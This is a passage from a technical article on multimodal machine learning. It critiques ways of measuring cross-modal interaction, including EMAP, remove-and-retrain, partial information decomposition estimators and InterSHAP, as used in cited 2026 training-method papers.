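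A fairer retrained baseline would be a support vector machine whose kernel is the sum of a text kernel and an image kernel. It could multiply features within a modality but not across modalities. Hessel and Lee recommend reporting the strongest possible additive model, but the only additive model they trained on these tasks was linear. It is therefore unclear whether an additive model could learn equally good single-modality terms, or whether training with cross-modal products helped the original support vector machine find them.

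Projection doesn't always produce the most accurate additive model. In the earlier example of a model that computes "and", EMAP gets half of the cases right, although an additive score can get all of them right. On VQA2, the EMAP of LXMERT scores 40.5%, while text-only networks, which are additive because their image term is constant, reach 44.3% on a different sample of questions. A model's EMAP score is therefore neither an upper nor a lower bound on what a trained additive model could achieve.

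The evidence for interaction is stronger when the two comparisons agree. On the Twitter overlap task, LXMERT scores 53.4. The linear model, which is trained without interactions, scores 51.3, and LXMERT's EMAP, which removes them after training, scores 51.0, so both are about two points lower.

### Differences between random seeds

Two copies of a model that differ only in their random training seed can still predict different classes for many examples. Hessel and Lee used this disagreement as a baseline for judging the effect of EMAP. The table shows how often the best model for each task predicts the same class as its EMAP, and how often it predicts the same class as a copy trained with another seed.

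| Task | Best model | Agreement with EMAP | Agreement with another seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram: intent | Support vector machine | 95.6% | 99.9% |
| Instagram: semiotic relation | Support vector machine | 95.9% | 99.1% |
| Instagram: contextual relation | Support vector machine | 97.4% | 100.0% |
| Twitter: sentiment, larger set | Support vector machine | 96.7% | 97.9% |
| Twitter: sentiment, smaller set | LXMERT | 98.0% | 92.4% |
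| Reddit: popularity | LXMERT | 96.3% | 87.6% |
| Twitter: overlap | LXMERT | 85.5% | 75.5% |

Hessel and Lee summarize the seed results as 96% agreement on average, which matches the mean of the first six rows. The results differ between the two kinds of model, however. Training a support vector machine is nearly deterministic, so removing interactions with EMAP changes more of its predictions than a new seed does. For LXMERT, a new seed changes more predictions than EMAP does on all three tasks.

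The number of changed predictions is also a poor measure of their effect on performance. On the overlap task, retraining LXMERT with a new seed changes 24.5% of its predictions but lowers its F1 score by only 0.2 points. EMAP changes 14.5% of them and lowers the score by 2.4 points, because its changes are more often for the worse. When only one of LXMERT and EMAP is right, LXMERT is right 55.2% of the time.

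A retrained comparison needs several runs of each network because predictions vary with the seed. Two LXMERT models with different seeds disagree on about one in eight Reddit examples, so a difference between one run of an additive network and one run of an interactive network could come from the seeds rather than from cross-modal interactions. EMAP avoids this noise by using the same weights on both sides of the comparison, but its result may not hold for a model trained with another seed.

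### Remove and retrain

Researchers also use retraining to test explanations. Kamalov cites one such method as a check on whether attributions identify what a model uses. Sara Hooker and colleagues introduced it in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2019), under the name *remove and retrain*:

1. Rank the pixels of every training and test image with the attribution method being tested.
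2. Replace the highest-ranked pixels with an uninformative value.
3. Train a new model on the altered images and measure its accuracy.
4. Compare the loss of accuracy with the loss from removing randomly chosen pixels.

Without step 3, accuracy could fall either because the removed pixels were informative or because the model had never been trained on such damaged images. Retraining includes damaged images in the new model's training data. Hooker and colleagues found that many popular attribution methods did no better than random rankings. Only certain methods that combine explanations for several noisy copies of an image did better.

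The main objection is that the retrained model is no longer the model being explained. In the example with two copies of the label, a correct attribution gives the image all the credit. If the image is removed and the model retrained, accuracy stays at 100% because the new model uses the text instead, so the test would reject a correct explanation. Removing pixels can also reveal the label. If the blanked-out pixels follow the outline of a bird, a new model can recognize the bird from its shape.

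To test the contribution of a whole modality, one can train a model without it. The paper on *MSCR*, a training method meant to encourage cross-modal interaction, reports the accuracy of such baselines on the video datasets CREMA-D (acted emotions), AVE (everyday events) and UCF101 (human actions). The Conformer models are larger than the ResNet models and use pretrained components.

| Dataset and encoders | Video only | Audio only | Separate models combined | One model trained jointly |
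|---|---|---|---|---|
| CREMA-D, ResNet | 55.4% | 60.6% | 71.7% | 62.6% |
| CREMA-D, Conformer | 69.4% | 76.0% | 84.6% | 74.6% |
| AVE, ResNet | 45.7% | 62.6% | 70.5% | 66.7% |
| AVE, Conformer | 75.5% | 76.5% | 88.4% | 82.2% |
| UCF101, ResNet | 38.5% | 30.3% | 52.8% | 47.7% |

Joint training does worse than combining two separately trained models in every row. In the second row, it does slightly worse than audio alone, although the gap is within the variation between runs. Adding the separately trained video model to the audio model there raises accuracy by 8.6 points, so the video contains useful information that joint training failed to extract. *MSCR* attributes this failure to one modality dominating the training. Someone who ran only a remove-and-retrain test on the joint model would conclude that video is useless in that row, or even harmful. A retrained baseline therefore measures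 how well training works as well as what the data contain.

Remove and retrain is harder to apply to interactions between individual patches and words, because hiding a patch to delete its interaction with one word also deletes its main effect and its interactions with every other word. The closest equivalent is to keep all the inputs and train a model whose architecture can only add the modalities' separate contributions, as in the sentiment comparison.

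### How to estimate unique, redundant and synergistic information

Partial information decomposition (PID), the split into redundant, unique and synergistic information, describes the data instead of a model and, as explained earlier, needs a further definition to fix the sizes of its parts. Liang and colleagues use a definition by Nils Bertschinger and others. It considers every distribution q that preserves how each modality relates to the label but may change which text accompanies which image. Writing p for the real distribution,

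S = MI_p(X₁,X₂;Y) − min over q of MI_q(X₁,X₂;Y)

U₁ = min over q of MI_q(X₁;Y | X₂)

Here MI(X₁;Y | X₂) is the information that X₁ adds about Y once X₂ is known. Synergy is the part of the total information that depends on how the modalities are paired.

For the "and" function, the four combinations of two binary inputs are equally common in the real data, and together the inputs carry 0.811 bits about the output. The output is 0 for the pairs (0,0), (0,1) and (1,0). We can rearrange the inputs among these examples to give (0,0), (0,0) and (1,1). Each input still has the same relation to the output, but the two inputs are now equal in every example, so the pair carries only as much information as either input alone, 0.311 bits. No rearrangement can go lower, because the pair always carries at least as much information as either input. Synergy is therefore 0.811 − 0.311 = 0.5 bits, the value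 given earlier.

For real data, Liang and colleagues offer two estimators. CVX sorts each modality's features into bins and finds the best q exactly by convex optimization. It can handle about 100 distinct values per modality, so BATCH provides an approximation for larger inputs such as images. In BATCH, two neural networks score every pairing of X₁ and X₂ in a batch for every label, producing a table like EMAP's. An algorithm then rescales the table until it matches the predictions of two single-modality classifiers, and training adjusts the networks to find the best q.

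Both estimators recover the exact values for "and", "or" and XOR. But BATCH relies on trained classifiers, so it shares a weakness with retrained baselines. If the text classifier fails to learn a pattern in the text, the estimate assigns that information to the wrong component. In the earlier XOR comparison, a PID estimate of synergy was higher with random labels (0.48) than for the data built to be synergistic (0.39).

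### Synergy without interaction

Even an exact PID doesn't show how much interaction a model needs. Suppose a two-class label is equally likely to be positive or negative, and the text and the image each indicate the correct class 80% of the time, with independent errors. By Bayes' rule, each raises or lowers the ideal logit by log 4, so an additive model is optimal.

The text and the image each carry 0.28 bits about the label, and together they carry 0.46. Because the text and image have the same relation to the label, we can rearrange the pairs within each class so that they always agree, which reduces the information they carry together to 0.28 bits. PID therefore gives 0.28 bits of redundancy, no unique information and 0.18 bits of synergy.

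This synergy comes entirely from adding the evidence from the two modalities. When text and image agree, the probability of the class they indicate rises from 80% to 94%, and when they disagree it falls to 50%. The second modality changes the model's confidence but not its accuracy, which stays at 80% because the model can only guess when the two disagree. A dataset with high estimated synergy may therefore need no interaction in the logits.

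### PID applied to models

Liang and colleagues also apply PID to models, by analyzing a model's predictions instead of the true labels. The result describes how the predictions relate to the inputs that occur in the data. If text and image are always equal, the functions v, (t + v)/2 and tv make identical predictions, and all of the information is redundant under PID in each case. PID therefore can't show that v ignores the text or that tv contains an interaction. Shapley values with conditional draws, discussed in the previous section, have the same limitation.

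In *Quantifying Modality Contributions via Disentangling Multimodal Representations*, Amit, Kashyap and colleagues (2026) apply PID to the internal representations of six vision-language models on six benchmarks. They report a persistent imbalance between the modalities, which they attribute to low synergy, and find that the way a model fuses its inputs strongly affects the split. Their method doesn't alter the inputs, so it doesn't require choosing a stand-in for a missing image.

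Internal representations raise a different problem because, after the first joint layer, the representation at a word's position can contain information about the image. Information "unique" to that position therefore need not come from the text. Liang and colleagues illustrate the effect of such mixing with points in a plane. When they replace the two coordinates with a distance and an angle, each of which depends on both coordinates, the PID changes, although the points and labels stay the same.

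Amit and colleagues derive each modality's contribution from its unique information. In XOR, neither modality has any unique information, so such a score has nothing to measure, even though both modalities are necessary. The score also excludes redundant information, even if the model gets all of it from the image.

### Interaction scores as evidence for training methods

The two 2026 training methods mentioned earlier both aim to increase synergy, and their papers cite higher InterSHAP scores as evidence. *Multimodal Information Interactions Bottleneck for Multimodal Self-Supervised Learning* adds a separate network stream for synergy. The stream is trained to predict the combined representation of another altered copy of the same example, while keeping its own representation different from the single-modality ones.

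This objective raised the average score on UR-FUNNY from 5.78% to 7.32% over 15 random seeds (p = 0.018). On the intensive-care data from MIMIC, the average score rose from 1.34% to 2.54% (p = 0.003). The test sets of two other datasets, MOSI (opinions) and MUSTARD (sarcasm), were too small for a reliable comparison. The significance tests on the larger datasets account for variation between seeds, but each uses a single set of test examples.

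Accuracy on UR-FUNNY also rose, from 63.8% to 65.4%, when the synergy objective was added to the method's other two objectives. When it was added to only one of them, accuracy rose from 63.5% to 63.9%. The paper gives no such comparison for MIMIC. These gains could come from better use of interactions or from better representations of each modality.

A synthetic test in the same paper provides more direct evidence. The model learned from pairs of images in which the texture of one determined the colour of the other, such as stripes with red. A linear classifier then used the learned representation to judge whether new pairs followed the rule. Its accuracy was 79.1%, compared with 71.4% for an earlier method and 50% (chance) for a method that only aligns the two images. Judging the pairs reliably requires comparing texture with colour, so higher accuracy here does indicate better use of the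 combination.

The evidence for *MSCR* is weaker. InterSHAP scores rose from 5.2% to 10.3% on CREMA-D, from 4.7% to 9.2% on AVE and from 12.1% to 18.2% on UCF101. But these models encode each modality separately and, by default, fuse them with a single linear layer. Each logit is therefore a sum of separate contributions from each modality, with no cross-modal interaction before or after the change in training. The paper introduces a more flexible fusion step only for a later test of another measure. It doesn't specify which output InterSHAP used, but class probabilities would explain the scores, because converting additive logits into probabilities creates interactions. The higher scores may therefore reflect a change in the models' confidence rather than in how the modalities interact.

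The method's training objective has a similar gap. It rewards the model when its loss is at least 0.04 or 0.05 lower than that of the average of two single-modality predictions. An additive model can easily meet this margin. If both modalities give the correct class a probability of 80%, their average is also 80%, for a loss of 0.22, whereas adding their log odds gives 94% and a loss of 0.06.

*MSCR* also reports *conditional recovery*, the model's accuracy on examples that all the single-modality predictors get wrong. On MOSI with video and text, it rose from 4.9% to 34.4%. Such recovery is also possible without cross-modal interaction. Suppose the video predictor gives anger 50%, fear 45% and sadness 5%, while the audio predictor gives sadness 50%, fear 45% and anger 5%. Both are wrong if the answer is fear, but adding their log probabilities and normalizing gives fear 80%. The recovery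 rates also cover different examples for each trained model, because each model has its own single-modality predictors, which make different mistakes.

A more informative experiment would be to train the model with and without the synergy objective, using several seeds, and compare accuracy before and after EMAP. If the objective raises accuracy but the gain disappears under EMAP, the gain comes from the model's interactions. If the gain remains, the single-modality terms have improved. Training a strong additive model on the same data would then show whether interactions are needed to reach that accuracy.
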